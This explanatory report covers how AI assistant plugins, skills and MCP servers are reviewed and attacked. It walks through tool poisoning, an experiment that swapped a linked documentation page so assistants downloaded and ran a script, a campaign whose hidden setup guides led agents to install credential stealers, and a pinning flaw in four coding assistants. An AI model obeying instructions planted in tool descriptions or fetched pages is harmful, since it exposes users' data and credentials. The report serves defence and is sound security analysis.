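Anthropic lets tools labeled read-only run without confirmation for each call, while tools labeled destructive always prompt the user. A developer could therefore remove the prompt by labeling a tool that deletes data as read-only. Anthropic also rejects any tool that can both read and change data through a general-purpose request, since one label couldn't describe it accurately.

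The developer supplies the labels, and the reviewers are supposed to catch mistakes. OpenAI lists mismatched labels among its common reasons for rejection, and as of April 2026, Anthropic attributed 30% of its rejections to missing labels. Honest developers probably made most of these mistakes, because someone planning a theft has good reason to fill in the form correctly.

A tool can be accurately labeled read-only and still send private data to an outside server. In Microsoft's example of the stolen invoices, the outside server offered to check a supplier's bank details. A tool that only looked up those details could truthfully be labeled read-only, but its server would still have received 30 invoices. OpenAI tries to limit this by requiring tools to request only the information they need and barring them from asking for a whole conversation "just in case". A reviewer can enforce that rule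 on the list of inputs, but a free-text input can hold almost anything.

### Anthropic's two levels of review

Anthropic scans each submitted server automatically and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label. Claude shows users a reminder before they connect to a Community server. Anthropic may later upgrade a listing to "Verified", after reviewers have tested every tool, but it says verification is not a security audit.

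Anthropic chooses which servers get the closer review based on how useful they are to Claude's users. That makes some sense for security, since a harmful plugin with many users can do more damage. But a little-used server with access to a company's entire email could receive only the automatic scan, and its tools would have the same access under either label.

Anthropic's directory policy addresses tool poisoning directly by forbidding descriptions that contain hidden or encoded instructions, attempts to interfere with other tools, or instructions to call tools the user didn't ask for. The poisoned descriptions in Invariant Labs' experiments broke these rules, so a reviewer who read them would have had clear grounds for rejection. The policy also forbids a plugin from telling Claude to fetch further instructions on how to behave from an outside source. Without this rule, a reviewer could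 approve a harmless description that pointed to text nobody had reviewed.

### The official MCP Registry

The Model Context Protocol project runs a registry with a much narrower purpose. Its listings point to code stored elsewhere, such as on npm. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that each server's name includes a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher must prove they control. This would prevent a stranger from publishing under Postmark's domain, but not from publishing a server called postmark-mcp under their own account.

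*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, from the Model Context Protocol project, promises to remove malware and spam but not servers with security vulnerabilities, and advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The project leaves code scanning to the package registries and to other catalogues that build on its listings.

The Model Context Protocol project deliberately chose not to check the servers listed in its registry for harmful code. At the registry's launch, Model Context Protocol (2025) described the listings as self-reported information for others to curate. The project advises makers of assistants to use these curated catalogues instead of connecting to its registry directly. If they connect directly, their users may see an official-looking list that nobody has checked for harmful code. Docker (2025), which makes software for running programs in containers, keeps one such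 catalogue and ties each server it builds to an exact version of the source code.

### What ClawHub changed after the 2026 campaign

In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. ClawHub calculates a digital fingerprint of each skill's files and looks for a match in VirusTotal's records. If there is none, it uploads the skill for analysis. According to The Hacker News (2026), ClawHub automatically approves skills that VirusTotal rates benign and adds a warning to suspicious ones. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that ClawHub blocks downloads of skills marked malicious.

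Malware scanning works best on harmful files, but a skill can do harm without containing one. OpenClaw's example, reported by IT Brief UK, is a tool that claims to summarise logs but sends the data elsewhere. ClawHub also screens skills with its own system, ClawScan, which was already in use between February and May, according to Unit 42. In June, OpenClaw announced that it had added NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner. An AI agent now reviews the results of SkillSpector, VirusTotal and OpenClaw's own static analysis, along with the skill's origin and moderation history. It rates each new version clean, suspicious or malicious before ClawHub publishes it.

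The two approaches disagreed on an earlier listing. In March 2026, ClawHub's *AIR SDK* page, for a web-browsing skill from a developer called Arcede, showed a "benign" result from VirusTotal and a "suspicious" one from ClawHub's own scan. ClawHub's scan found that the skill's instructions had the user download and run code from npm and change OpenClaw's settings, which the skill hadn't declared. It also found that the developer's promise never to send personal data could not be confirmed from the skill alone. These findings don't mean the skill was harmful, but a user would have good reason to want to know them.

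### How often three scanners agreed

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared the three scanners' results for the latest public versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills as of 31 May 2026. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, so they were partly assessing their own tools.

| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | Flagged among the 206 that ClawScan rated malicious |
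|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files and web addresses, using about 70 antivirus and reputation services | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in code and text | 4,434 (6.6%) | 26 |
| SkillSpector | Written instructions and declared abilities | 32,856 (48.7%) | 14 |

Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the total. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and only 468 skills were flagged by all three. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both.

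That last figure overstates the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged so many skills that its overlap with VirusTotal couldn't have exceeded 16%, even if it had flagged everything VirusTotal did. It flagged 63% of the skills VirusTotal flagged, compared with 49% of all skills, so the two agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

Scanners disagree mainly because they look for different things. SkillSpector flags a skill for having powers that could do damage, whether or not anyone has misused them. It gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer, while ClawScan rated the same skill clean because it did this openly. Scanners built to find malware and risky code tend to miss problems written in ordinary language. VirusTotal and static analysis both raised no flag for 77.2% of suspicious skills, whose ratings rested on other evidence.

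A registry can't solve this by counting how many scanners flag a skill. If it blocked only skills that all three scanners flagged, it would have caught at most 14 of the 206 that ClawScan rated malicious. If it blocked every skill with at least one flag, it would have caught 156 of them but also blocked more than 35,000 other skills. The remaining 50 had no flags, and ClawScan identified them from information such as their source and ClawHub's moderation records.

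A language model produced ClawScan's ratings and people didn't check the set as a whole, so the ratings aren't proof. ClawScan also uses the scanners' results, so the 150 skills in VirusTotal's row don't show that VirusTotal catches 73% of malicious skills. The comparison between scanners doesn't depend on the ratings, so it doesn't have this problem.

A suspicious rating can be useful even when nobody intends harm. One skill for controlling Roku television devices came from a known OpenClaw maintainer, but it could also receive commands through the messaging app Telegram without a clear check on who sent them. The skill's description didn't explain this properly. An attacker could exploit such a flaw without the maintainer's help.

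### Why most alarms about a rare threat are false

Even a fairly accurate scanner will produce mostly false alarms if very few plugins are malicious. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 160 are malicious, the 0.16% share that Liu and colleagues found. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
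|---|---|---|---|
| In the registry | 160 | 99,840 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 152 | 1,997 | 2,149 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 97,843 | 97,851 |

Only 152 of the 2,149 flagged skills, about 7%, are malicious. The general formula is:

Share of alarms that are correct = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of skills that are malicious, d is the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and f is the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags. When p is very small, the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on f. Catching every malicious skill would raise that share only from 7.1% to 7.4%, while reducing f from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to about 60%.

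Far more of the same scanner's alarms would be correct on a registry under attack. If 12% of skills were malicious, as on ClawHub in early February, 87% of its alarms would be correct. For the same reason, the 99.6% precision that Liu and colleagues reported, from a test in which half the skills were malicious, doesn't predict their method's precision on a whole registry.

Similarly, of the 5,225 ClawHub skills that VirusTotal flagged, ClawScan rated 150 (2.9%) malicious, 3,228 suspicious and 1,847 clean. The suspicious ratings mean the rest weren't all false alarms, but someone checking VirusTotal's list by hand would have gone through about 35 skills for each one ClawScan rated malicious.

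A registry that blocks everything its scanner flags will therefore shut out many honest developers. If it only adds warnings, users may see too many. ClawScan rated 37.8% of ClawHub's skills suspicious, which Koc and colleagues interpret as advice to review a skill before trusting it. Users who see this warning on more than a third of skills will probably start to ignore it.

The example is more encouraging about skills that pass the scan, since only 8 of those 97,851 are malicious, or about one in 12,000, compared with one in 625 before scanning. However, this depends on the assumed detection rate of 95%, which attackers can work to lower, especially if they can test a skill on the same scanners before submitting it. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) is public software that anyone can run, so companies can use it to check skills themselves, but attackers can also use it to practise.

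### The same weaknesses in earlier assistants

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had a large catalogue of third-party skills years before ClawHub. A study of 90,194 Alexa skills by Lentzsch and colleagues, cited by Koc and colleagues, found weak vetting, arbitrary names and incomplete disclosure of permissions. Developers could also change the code on their own servers after approval. Iqbal and colleagues later examined hundreds of early ChatGPT plugins and traced many of their concerns to outsiders writing the plugins and to ChatGPT's reliance on descriptions in ordinary language.

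OpenAI's identity checks now address part of the naming problem, although the MCP Registry's check covers only the account or domain. Remote code is still a problem for both OpenAI and Anthropic because the developer controls the server. Incomplete disclosure also continues, as with ClawHub's Roku skill. A skill on the user's computer is easier to inspect than Alexa's remote code, but it can do more damage if the inspection fails.

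### How strict should a directory be?

The best argument for strict review is that it makes large-scale attacks harder. The ClawHub campaign depended on publishing hundreds of skills within days. Having to provide a verified identity and a video for each submission would have slowed it considerably, even if no reviewer had recognised the malware. The same requirements would do much less to stop a patient attacker with a single convincing plugin.

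There is little direct evidence of how much safer the curated directories are. Researchers have mostly searched open registries, where they can download everything.

Strict review takes time. OpenAI gives no estimate of how long a review will take and refuses requests to speed one up. Changes to a plugin's skills also need a new review, so a developer who finds a dangerous mistake in a skill's instructions may have to wait to publish the correction.

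Review also keeps out some useful plugins. OpenAI won't approve unofficial connectors to another company's service. That rule would have kept out the copied Postmark server, but it excludes honest volunteers who build connectors that the company hasn't provided. Anthropic generally doesn't accept plugins that transfer money, which protects users from some expensive mistakes but excludes banks with a legitimate payment service.

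The rules also give the companies considerable power over developers. OpenAI can remove a plugin at any time, for any reason and without notice, and Anthropic reserves a similar right. This lets them act quickly when a plugin turns out to be stealing data. But OpenAI's guidelines also state that plugins should do something its products don't already do, which gives the company grounds to reject plugins that compete with its own features. Developers can appeal only to OpenAI, which doesn't accept Anthropic's approval in place of its own review.

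Developers can avoid review delays by asking users to add a custom server or install a plugin manually, so a stricter directory may push some people towards unreviewed plugins. As a compromise, Anthropic lists servers under a Community label after an automatic scan and reserves the slower review for a smaller number. This works only if users notice the label and understand that even a Verified server hasn't had a security audit.

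## Can an approved plugin change after approval?

A review covers a plugin as it was on the day of the check, but people may use it for months afterward. Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use", meaning that something changes after the check but before it is used. Plugins are prone to it because their parts are in different places, often under different people's control.

| What can change | Who can change it | What the user may notice |
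|---|---|---|
| The package | The developer, or a thief with the developer's account | A new version number, if anything |
| A remote server's code | The server's operator | Nothing |
| A tool's description | The server's operator | Nothing, unless the assistant compares it with the approved one |
| An outside page that the plugin consults | Whoever controls the page | Nothing, since the plugin's own files stay the same |
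| The owner of the repository | The old owner, or a thief | Often nothing, since the name and address can stay the same |

The harmful update to the postmark-mcp package came with a new version number. A plugin installed straight from a repository may change without one. Red Hat warns in its advice on Claude Code plugins that, without pinning, a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever code is in the repository at that moment.

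### AIR's skill with a link

In June 2026, AIR, the firm that later reported the TrojanPony campaign, tested whether a skill could pass its checks and then become dangerous without any change to its files. The skill, brand-landingpage, interviewed users about their brand and then built a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR says the preparation took less than an hour.

The skill needed some of Google's software to work with Stitch. It told the assistant to get the installation steps from a documentation page, whose address contained the name Stitch but belonged to AIR. The Hacker News describes how the experiment went:

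1. AIR offered the skill to a marketplace repository on GitHub that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The repository accepted it after a few days, so the skill could borrow the repository's popularity.
2. The documentation link led to Google's real instructions. AIR tested the skill against scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those that the skills.sh registry uses, and all of them marked it safe.
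3. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
4. Once many people had installed it, AIR replaced the page behind the link. The new page told assistants to download and run a script.
5. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

The scanners examined only the files in the package, and those files contained no harmful code. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, the developer and trainer Hoppe (2026) found that the skill's instructions told the assistant to treat the documentation as authoritative, install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details. Only the address in the instructions was wrong, and an honest author might well write the rest for a new product whose installation steps change often.

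Hoppe thinks anyone who didn't already know Google's address had no chance of noticing. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because a reviewer could have looked up Stitch and found the real site. But the reviewer would have to do this for every link in every skill, and it would only catch pages that belong to the wrong person. The owner of a genuine documentation page can also change it or lose control of it.

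### What others could confirm about the experiment

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 assistants, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them from the email addresses the script sent back. If the count is correct, it is better evidence than a download figure, because it includes only assistants that followed the new instructions. But nobody outside AIR has confirmed the number, and the company was launching its own managed skill marketplace when it published the result.

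AIR has since written that it "seized control" of these assistants, but the script only collected email addresses. A real attacker could have used the same opening to run other code, limited by what each assistant could access. AIR's claim that it could have fully controlled every assistant is also unconfirmed.

There is better evidence for the method than for the numbers. Hoppe found the proposal to add the skill, its review and the skill file on GitHub. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* repeats AIR's account that the skill spread until its removal, but Hoppe could still open the file in the marketplace's repository on 23 September.

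Three weeks before AIR published, the security firm Trail of Bits also got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. According to The Hacker News, the firm concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep adjusting the package until it passes. Anthropic's documentation already warned that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the pages can change after someone has vetted the skill.

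### The skills that turned harmful on skills.sh

AIR left its skill alone and changed a page outside it. In a criminal campaign the following month, an attacker changed the skills themselves. The campaign used skills.sh, a public registry that the software company Vercel runs, and imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives the dates for the Paperclip copies:

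| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copied Paperclip's entire public project under a similar name |
| 5 July | skills.sh first showed installs of the copied skills, which still matched the originals |
| 6 July | The attacker added harmful code elsewhere in the project but left the skills unchanged |
| 11 July | The attacker added a harmful setup guide to the skills, which were eighth on the registry's trending list that day |
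| 30 July | The attacker added code that ran automatically when someone installed the copied project |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity |

The harmful instructions were in a setup guide, a secondary file that the assistant was to open only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. The main files described ordinary tasks, so someone who read only the first file would have found nothing wrong. Some skills referred the assistant to another skill, which referred it to the guide. An assistant that followed the guide downloaded a program that searched more than 100 places for keys, passwords and cloud credentials and sent what it found to the attacker.

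The same attacker put two harmful packages on PyPI in July. Researchers detected one in under two hours and the other in under one, but the harmful skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks. A likely reason is that the PyPI packages contained the credential-stealing code, while the skills contained written directions for fetching it. Software built to recognise malicious code can easily miss such directions.

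### What 1.7 million installs means

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family of Paperclip skills. Zenity stresses that this isn't the number of users and that it doesn't know how many victims there were.

People seem to have usually installed the six skills as a set, because their install counts were similar. On 11 July, the leading skill's counter showed 7,800 installs and all six together showed 46,600, an average of nearly 7,800 each. Several skills later showed nearly 300,000 each. If each installation of the set added one to every skill's counter, the combined count of 1.7 million represents roughly 300,000 installations, and fewer users if some people installed the set more than once.

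Even that may be too high. One skill already had 2,264 installs on 5 July, which is a lot for a three-day-old copy of someone else's project, so some may have been automated. People who installed the skills before 11 July received harmless setup instructions and would have needed to update or reinstall to get the harmful ones. Those early installs mainly helped the attacker by making the skills look popular. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells security for AI agents and used the announcement to promote its own free scanner.

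### Repositories that change hands

An attacker can take over a skill that people already use. In research it calls SkillJacking, AIR counted 925 such skills that someone had hijacked by taking over their repositories, and it says they affected 134,000 assistants. Both figures are AIR's own, and its summary in *Plugin4Shell* doesn't make clear how many of the takeovers criminals carried out or whether the hijacked skills did any harm.

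An attacker can gain control of a plugin's repository by stealing the maintainer's account or by getting the owner to hand it over. Users may not notice, because the assistant still fetches the plugin from the same address, and the old owner's reviews and stars may still be there.

### How pinning is supposed to work

Pinning is meant to keep later changes to a repository from affecting the plugin. Many plugins come from repositories that use Git, a system for tracking changes to code. Git records each saved state of a project as a commit and calculates a hash for it, a string of 40 characters that depends on the files' contents. Changing a file produces a different hash, so each hash identifies an exact version of the project.

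After reviewing a plugin, a marketplace can list the hash of the commit it reviewed in its catalogue. The assistant should then install only that commit, even if the developer later adds harmful code or someone takes over the repository. A hash is more secure than a version number such as 1.0.16, because a developer can sometimes attach an old number to new code.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that GitHub's documentation describes a pinned installation as unaffected by later changes to the repository. This protection depends on the assistant checking what it receives.

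### Four assistants didn't check what they had received

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it calls Plugin4Shell in the programming assistants Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each assistant requested the reviewed commit but didn't check that it had received that commit. Someone who controlled the repository could supply different code by exploiting an ambiguity in how Git looks things up. The assistant would install that code and still report the pinned version.

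According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the missing step takes only one extra line, which makes the assistant check the commit actually on the disk and stop if it doesn't match the pin.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace approved a newer version and changed the pin, the assistant would fetch the plugin again and could receive the attacker's code without any action by the user. The attacker had to control the plugin's repository and wait for a new installation or an update. AIR showed that the attack worked against all four assistants, but this does not prove that criminals had used it.

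AIR found the flaw in May and told the companies in June. They responded as follows:

| Assistant | Response | Latest published status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic released a fix in June | Fixed from version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI released a fix, which AIR confirmed on 12 August | Fixed from version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft, GitHub's owner, had released no fix when AIR published | No fix reported as of 6 October |
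| Gemini CLI | Google said on 4 August that it was retiring the product and wouldn't fix it | Remaining installations stay vulnerable |

Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer assistant, Antigravity, which doesn't use the pinning system the attack depends on. No announcement of a fix for Copilot had been found by early December 2026.

GitHub objected that its platform doesn't allow the misleading names the attack relies on. According to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from repositories hosted elsewhere. Both points are correct. AIR says that GitHub blocks such names, while Bitbucket, a competing service, and privately run Git servers allow them. GitHub's block would therefore have protected Claude Code, Codex and Copilot users who got all their plugins from GitHub, which hosts a great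 many of them, so AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents affected" looks too high as an estimate of how many were at risk. The block doesn't help with Gemini CLI, which had a different version of the flaw.

The objection also doesn't remove the need for a fix, because the assistant would still depend on every host having the same rule. Until Copilot checks the commit itself, users can reduce the risk by limiting where their plugins come from. Organisations can set these limits centrally, and GitHub says individual users can't redirect a plugin or marketplace that a managed policy controls.

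Digital Matters found that the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 don't mention the fix for the flaw. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier for known vulnerabilities, and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. A company that installs urgent updates only in response to an advisory could easily have kept the older version.

### Comparing the remedies

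Four remedies deal with different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a content hash | Any change to the reviewed files | Harm that the review missed; anything the plugin fetches later |
| Checking a signature | Files from someone without the developer's signing key | A harmful update from the developer, or from a thief with the key |
| Asking again when tool definitions change | New tools, inputs or descriptions | New behaviour behind the same definition |
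| Bundling outside content | Changes to pages the plugin would otherwise consult | Live data; further downloads that the bundled text calls for |

A hash check would have protected users who had pinned postmark-mcp to an earlier version or the Paperclip skills to their state on 5 July. It would not have helped in AIR's experiment, where every file stayed the same. Pinning also delays useful changes such as security fixes, which users don't get until someone reviews the new version and moves the pin.

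Users can partly avoid this drawback by waiting a few days before accepting a new version. Researchers found the two PyPI packages within hours, and the tampered Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours, so a short delay would have kept all three away from most users. It wouldn't have helped against the skills on skills.sh. Delay also works only if someone else examines the new version in the meantime.

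A developer can sign each release with a private key, and the user's software then checks that the same key signed the update. Unlike with a hash, users don't need a new pin for each version from the same developer. A signature can protect them even after an attacker takes over the repository.

iTnews' *Flaw in GNU's code forge could have let attackers backdoor Bash* describes a case outside AI. In 2025, researchers at the security firm Hacktron broke into the site that hosts the source code of Bash, the shell on almost every Linux computer. They logged in as its maintainer, Chet Ramey, and could have given themselves the right to change the code, though they didn't. A planted change still wouldn't have reached users automatically. Ramey signs each release, so the change would probably have had to escape his notice first.

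The protection is weaker if the signing key is stored in the same account as the code, since a thief may get both. A signature also doesn't protect users from a dishonest developer, and a record of where a package came from doesn't show what is in it. For one of the PyPI packages in the Paperclip campaign, the attacker published harmless source code on GitHub. An automated process in that repository then sent PyPI a different, harmful file that the attacker had uploaded by hand. PyPI's record of the package's origin would have pointed to the right repository, and a reviewer who read the source code there would have approved code that was different from what was in the package.

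Asking for approval again suits tools whose definitions come from a server. The assistant stores the names, descriptions and inputs that the user approved, and asks again if the server later sends different ones. Changes to settings also need new approval. The security vendor Canyon Road lists a flaw from August 2025, which Check Point named MCPoison, that let an attacker change an MCP server's settings after the user had approved them. The attacker's code then ran every time the user opened the project.

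The comparison has to continue during use, because a server can change its instructions to the model partway through a session, as the server in the Deadbugz campaign did. The comparison won't catch new instructions that a server puts in a tool's results instead of the tool's description.

Honest developers reword descriptions all the time, and users who have to approve every small correction will soon approve everything. An assistant could highlight what changed and ask for approval only when there are new inputs, new tools or a change in meaning, although judging a change in meaning would probably require another model. In business accounts, administrators can set a default for actions that a plugin adds later.

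Bundling would have dealt with AIR's experiment most directly. If the skill had contained the Stitch documentation, the scanners could have read it, and a hash would have covered it. But a bundled copy goes out of date, which is why an honest author might prefer a link. The bundled instructions may also tell the assistant to download other software, so the author has to pin that as well. Some plugins exist to fetch information that changes, such as weather forecasts, and a bundled copy of that information would soon be useless.

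### Why none of this fixes a remote server

All four remedies compare what the user has now with what a reviewer or user approved earlier. The user of a remote MCP server has its address, a list of tool definitions and the results of their own requests, but never the code.

Suppose a reviewer approves a remote calendar server whose search tool returns matching events. A month later, the server's operator adds a line of code that saves a copy of every event the tool finds. The server still has the same address and a valid certificate. The tool has the same description and returns the same results, so the assistant has no reason to ask for approval again.

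Pinning the address only ensures that the assistant contacts the same server. The operator could publish and sign the server's source code, but the user would still have to trust that the server was running that code. A dishonest operator could also hide changes from repeated tests by recognising the reviewers' test account and treating it differently.

If the operator makes the code available, a user can run a pinned copy instead of connecting to the remote server. The operator then can't change that copy without the user's knowledge. But the copy runs on the user's computer, so a mistake in the original review could expose the user's files as well as their calendar.

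## What should a plugin's permissions say?

A permission can prevent harm that reviewers miss. If a calendar plugin can read only free and busy times, it can't leak the name of the user's doctor, whatever code its developer adds after the review. This works only if the permission is narrow enough to rule out the harmful action and something other than the plugin enforces it.

### A definition of excess

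Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, gives a formal test for a plugin that goes beyond its permissions:

⋃ π(o) ⊈ P_decl, where the union covers every o in B(p)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The plugin |
| P_decl | The set of permissions that the plugin declares |
| B(p) | The set of operations that the plugin performs when it runs |
| o | One of those operations |
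| π(o) | The set of permissions that operation o requires |
| ⋃ | The union, which combines all those sets into one |
| ⊈ | "Is not a subset of" |

Applying the test means listing everything the plugin does, working out which permissions each operation requires, and combining them. If the combined set contains any permission that the plugin didn't declare, the plugin has exceeded its permissions.

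Ge uses this test to define a malicious plugin, but it doesn't measure intent. A thief can pass it by declaring every possible permission, and an honest developer who forgets to declare something will fail. Shen and colleagues list requesting more access than a tool needs as a separate threat. Checking a plugin therefore requires comparing what it does with what it declares, and what it declares with what its job requires.

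The first comparison is also hard to complete, because nobody outside the developer's team may know all of B(p). A tester sees only the operations that happen during the test. The server in the Deadbugz campaign, for example, behaved harmlessly for its first three calls.

### An email plugin with a hidden recipient

Suppose a plugin works like postmark-mcp, the email server whose developer secretly received a copy of every message. A user asks the assistant to email an invoice to a customer. The plugin performs two operations: o₁ sends the invoice to the customer, and o₂ sends a copy to the developer. Whether it has exceeded its permissions depends on how detailed they are:

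| Declared permission | Required for o₁ | Required for o₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | Send email | Send email | Within the declaration |
| Send email to the customer | Send email to the customer | Send email to the developer | Exceeds the declaration |

With the first declaration, the union contains only "send email", which the plugin declared. With the second, it has two members, only one of which the plugin declared.

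Ge's notation, taken literally, gives the first result because it represents permissions as a subset of the system's tools, and both operations use the same tool. The formula works equally well with narrower permissions, but someone has to define them first.

The customer changes from one request to the next, so a practical permission needs either a list of allowed addresses or a rule such as "only recipients the user named in this request". A list is easier to enforce, but it would let the plugin send one customer's invoice to another.

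### Who can enforce a limit on recipients?

The assistant can check the recipient in the model's call against the allowed list before it forwards the call to the plugin. Calls to postmark-mcp would have passed this check, because the plugin's code added the developer's address afterwards.

The mail service can catch the extra recipient because it receives the finished message with every address on it. The list of allowed recipients has to come from the user or their company, perhaps as an account setting, because a dishonest developer could add an address to a list supplied by the plugin. An OAuth scope for sending email usually doesn't limit who can receive it, so the service would need to enforce the list as an additional rule.

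A filter on the company's network could do the same job if it can read outgoing messages. Allowing the plugin to contact only the mail service wouldn't be enough, because both copies go through that service. If the plugin is a remote server, its messages don't cross the user's network, so the mail service has to do the check.

A limit on the model's call still helps against attacks such as Invariant Labs' shadowing experiment, where the call itself contained the attacker's address.

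Telling the model to respect the limit is a poor substitute for checking each call. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with 500 attacks each in two set-ups. On average, the attacks got the models to misuse their tools 79% of the time when the models planned their steps in advance and 91% when they didn't. Shaikh and Montaruli found that some newer models resist attacks far better, but a permission that depends on the model has to be reconsidered whenever the model changes.

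### Five levels of detail

Permissions can be set at several levels, and each leaves something uncontrolled:

| Level | Example for an email plugin | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plugin | The plugin is on | Everything the plugin can do |
| Read or write | It may read but not change or send anything | Reading every message |
| Single tool | It may send but not delete | Sending anything to anyone |
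| Parameter values | It may send only to company addresses | Sending a colleague something they shouldn't see |
| Flow of data | It may not send salary data outside the company | Hidden actions by the plugin's own code |

OpenAI lets administrators of business workspaces enable an app, allow its read actions or its write actions, and switch individual actions on or off. Selecting all read actions also turns on a setting that enables any read actions the developer adds later, and selecting all read and write actions does the same for every new action. An administrator who wants to allow only the actions that existed at the time of approval has to change that setting.

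Permissions that cover a whole tool are often too broad. A task that requires sending one email needs the email tool, but an attacker can then use that tool to write to anyone. A rule that restricts parameter values, the inputs in a tool call, can allow the intended email and block the attacker's.

Sometimes even the inputs aren't enough. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, point out that the same email call can be safe when its text comes from a public document and unsafe when it comes from a private file. Their system, FORGE, keeps a record of what the model has read and which later actions that material could have influenced. One of their example rules blocks an action if all three of these are true:

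1. It sends something outside the organisation.
2. Untrusted material could have influenced it.
3. It could contain sensitive material.

The second and third properties spread. If the model reads an untrusted file and then writes a message, FORGE treats the message and anything that depends on it as influenced by the file.

In the office manager example, the builder's quote is untrusted and the salary list is sensitive. An email to an outside address would depend on both, so the rule would block it. A message to Sam, a colleague, would also depend on both, but the rule would allow it because it stays within the company.

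The rule would also stop the manager from sending the salary list to an outside accountant if the model had read the builder's quote earlier in the session. FORGE can detect only that the quote could have affected the message, not whether it did. Palumbo and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, FORGE was about as secure as older methods that track data flow, and the assistant completed substantially more tasks.

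### Parameter constraints in ChatGPT

Limits on parameter values are already in commercial use. OpenAI lets administrators of its Enterprise service set what it calls parameter constraints, which are fixed rules about what the model can put in a tool's inputs. Its examples include:

- an email tool that accepts only recipients at approved domains;
- a file-sharing tool with the same limit;
- a GitHub tool that can fetch issues only from the organisation's own repositories;
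- an email search that covers only approved senders.

The last two constraints limit what the model can retrieve. Instructions that a stranger plants in an email or a GitHub issue are less likely to reach the model if it can't retrieve that email or issue. This would have helped in the GitHub case that Shen and colleagues describe, if the constraint had covered the tool that read the malicious file.

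The model can consider the constraints before it writes a call, so ChatGPT can explain them and help the user change the request. Otherwise, the user might see only a failed action, and the model might keep trying variations.

These constraints apply to the call that the model makes, so they wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp. An administrator also has to cover every relevant input. If an email tool has separate inputs for ordinary recipients and blind copies, a rule for the first doesn't restrict the second. Inputs that accept free text are even harder to constrain. In Microsoft's example of the stolen invoices, requiring the input to be a single supplier number could have worked, if the tool needed nothing else to do its job.

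### What today's manifests declare

A manifest is the file that describes a plugin to the assistant that installs it, so it would be a natural place to declare permissions. OpenClaw's skills declare theirs in their metadata, but Ge examined OpenClaw's source code in March 2026 and found that nothing checked whether a skill's behaviour matched its declaration. Users also couldn't limit a skill to one folder in OpenClaw's workspace, such as current projects, while keeping it out of the neighbouring folder that held the assistant's memory.

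A Codex plugin's manifest gives the plugin's name, version and developer, describes its capabilities, points to its parts and links to its privacy policy. OpenAI presents this as a way to make a plugin easier to review, but the limits are in Codex's own settings, where an administrator can restrict the sandbox, the approval rules and the MCP servers that users can enable. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* likewise describes a Claude Code plugin's manifest as a metadata file.

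In August 2026, a group of companies released Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format that lets a developer package skills and MCP servers once for several assistants. People from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed it, according to Kirschner's *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (2026). In *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, Google announced that it was joining them. GitHub made support generally available on 12 August (*Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app*, 2026).

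The Agent Plugins specification allows ten fields in the manifest, including the plugin's name, author and licence, but none for permissions. If a developer adds a "permissions" field, the assistant must report it, ignore it and load the plugin. A developer can put extra information in a section reserved for one assistant, but other assistants will ignore it.

A separate file lists the plugin's MCP servers, with the start command for each local one and the web address of each remote one. A reviewer can see from it what will start and where the assistant will connect, but not what a program can read or whom it can contact once it is running. The format requires assistants to reject package files that lead outside the plugin's own folder, but the Agent Plugins specification warns that this doesn't sandbox the programs a plugin starts.

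The format deliberately omits permissions. Kirschner, who helps maintain it, lists permissions, approval, sandboxing and publisher identity among the matters left to others, mainly the makers of each assistant. A reasonable argument for this is that a shared permission could give users false confidence if some assistants ignored it. The disadvantage is that the same package can have much more access in one assistant than in another, and users can't tell this from the package.

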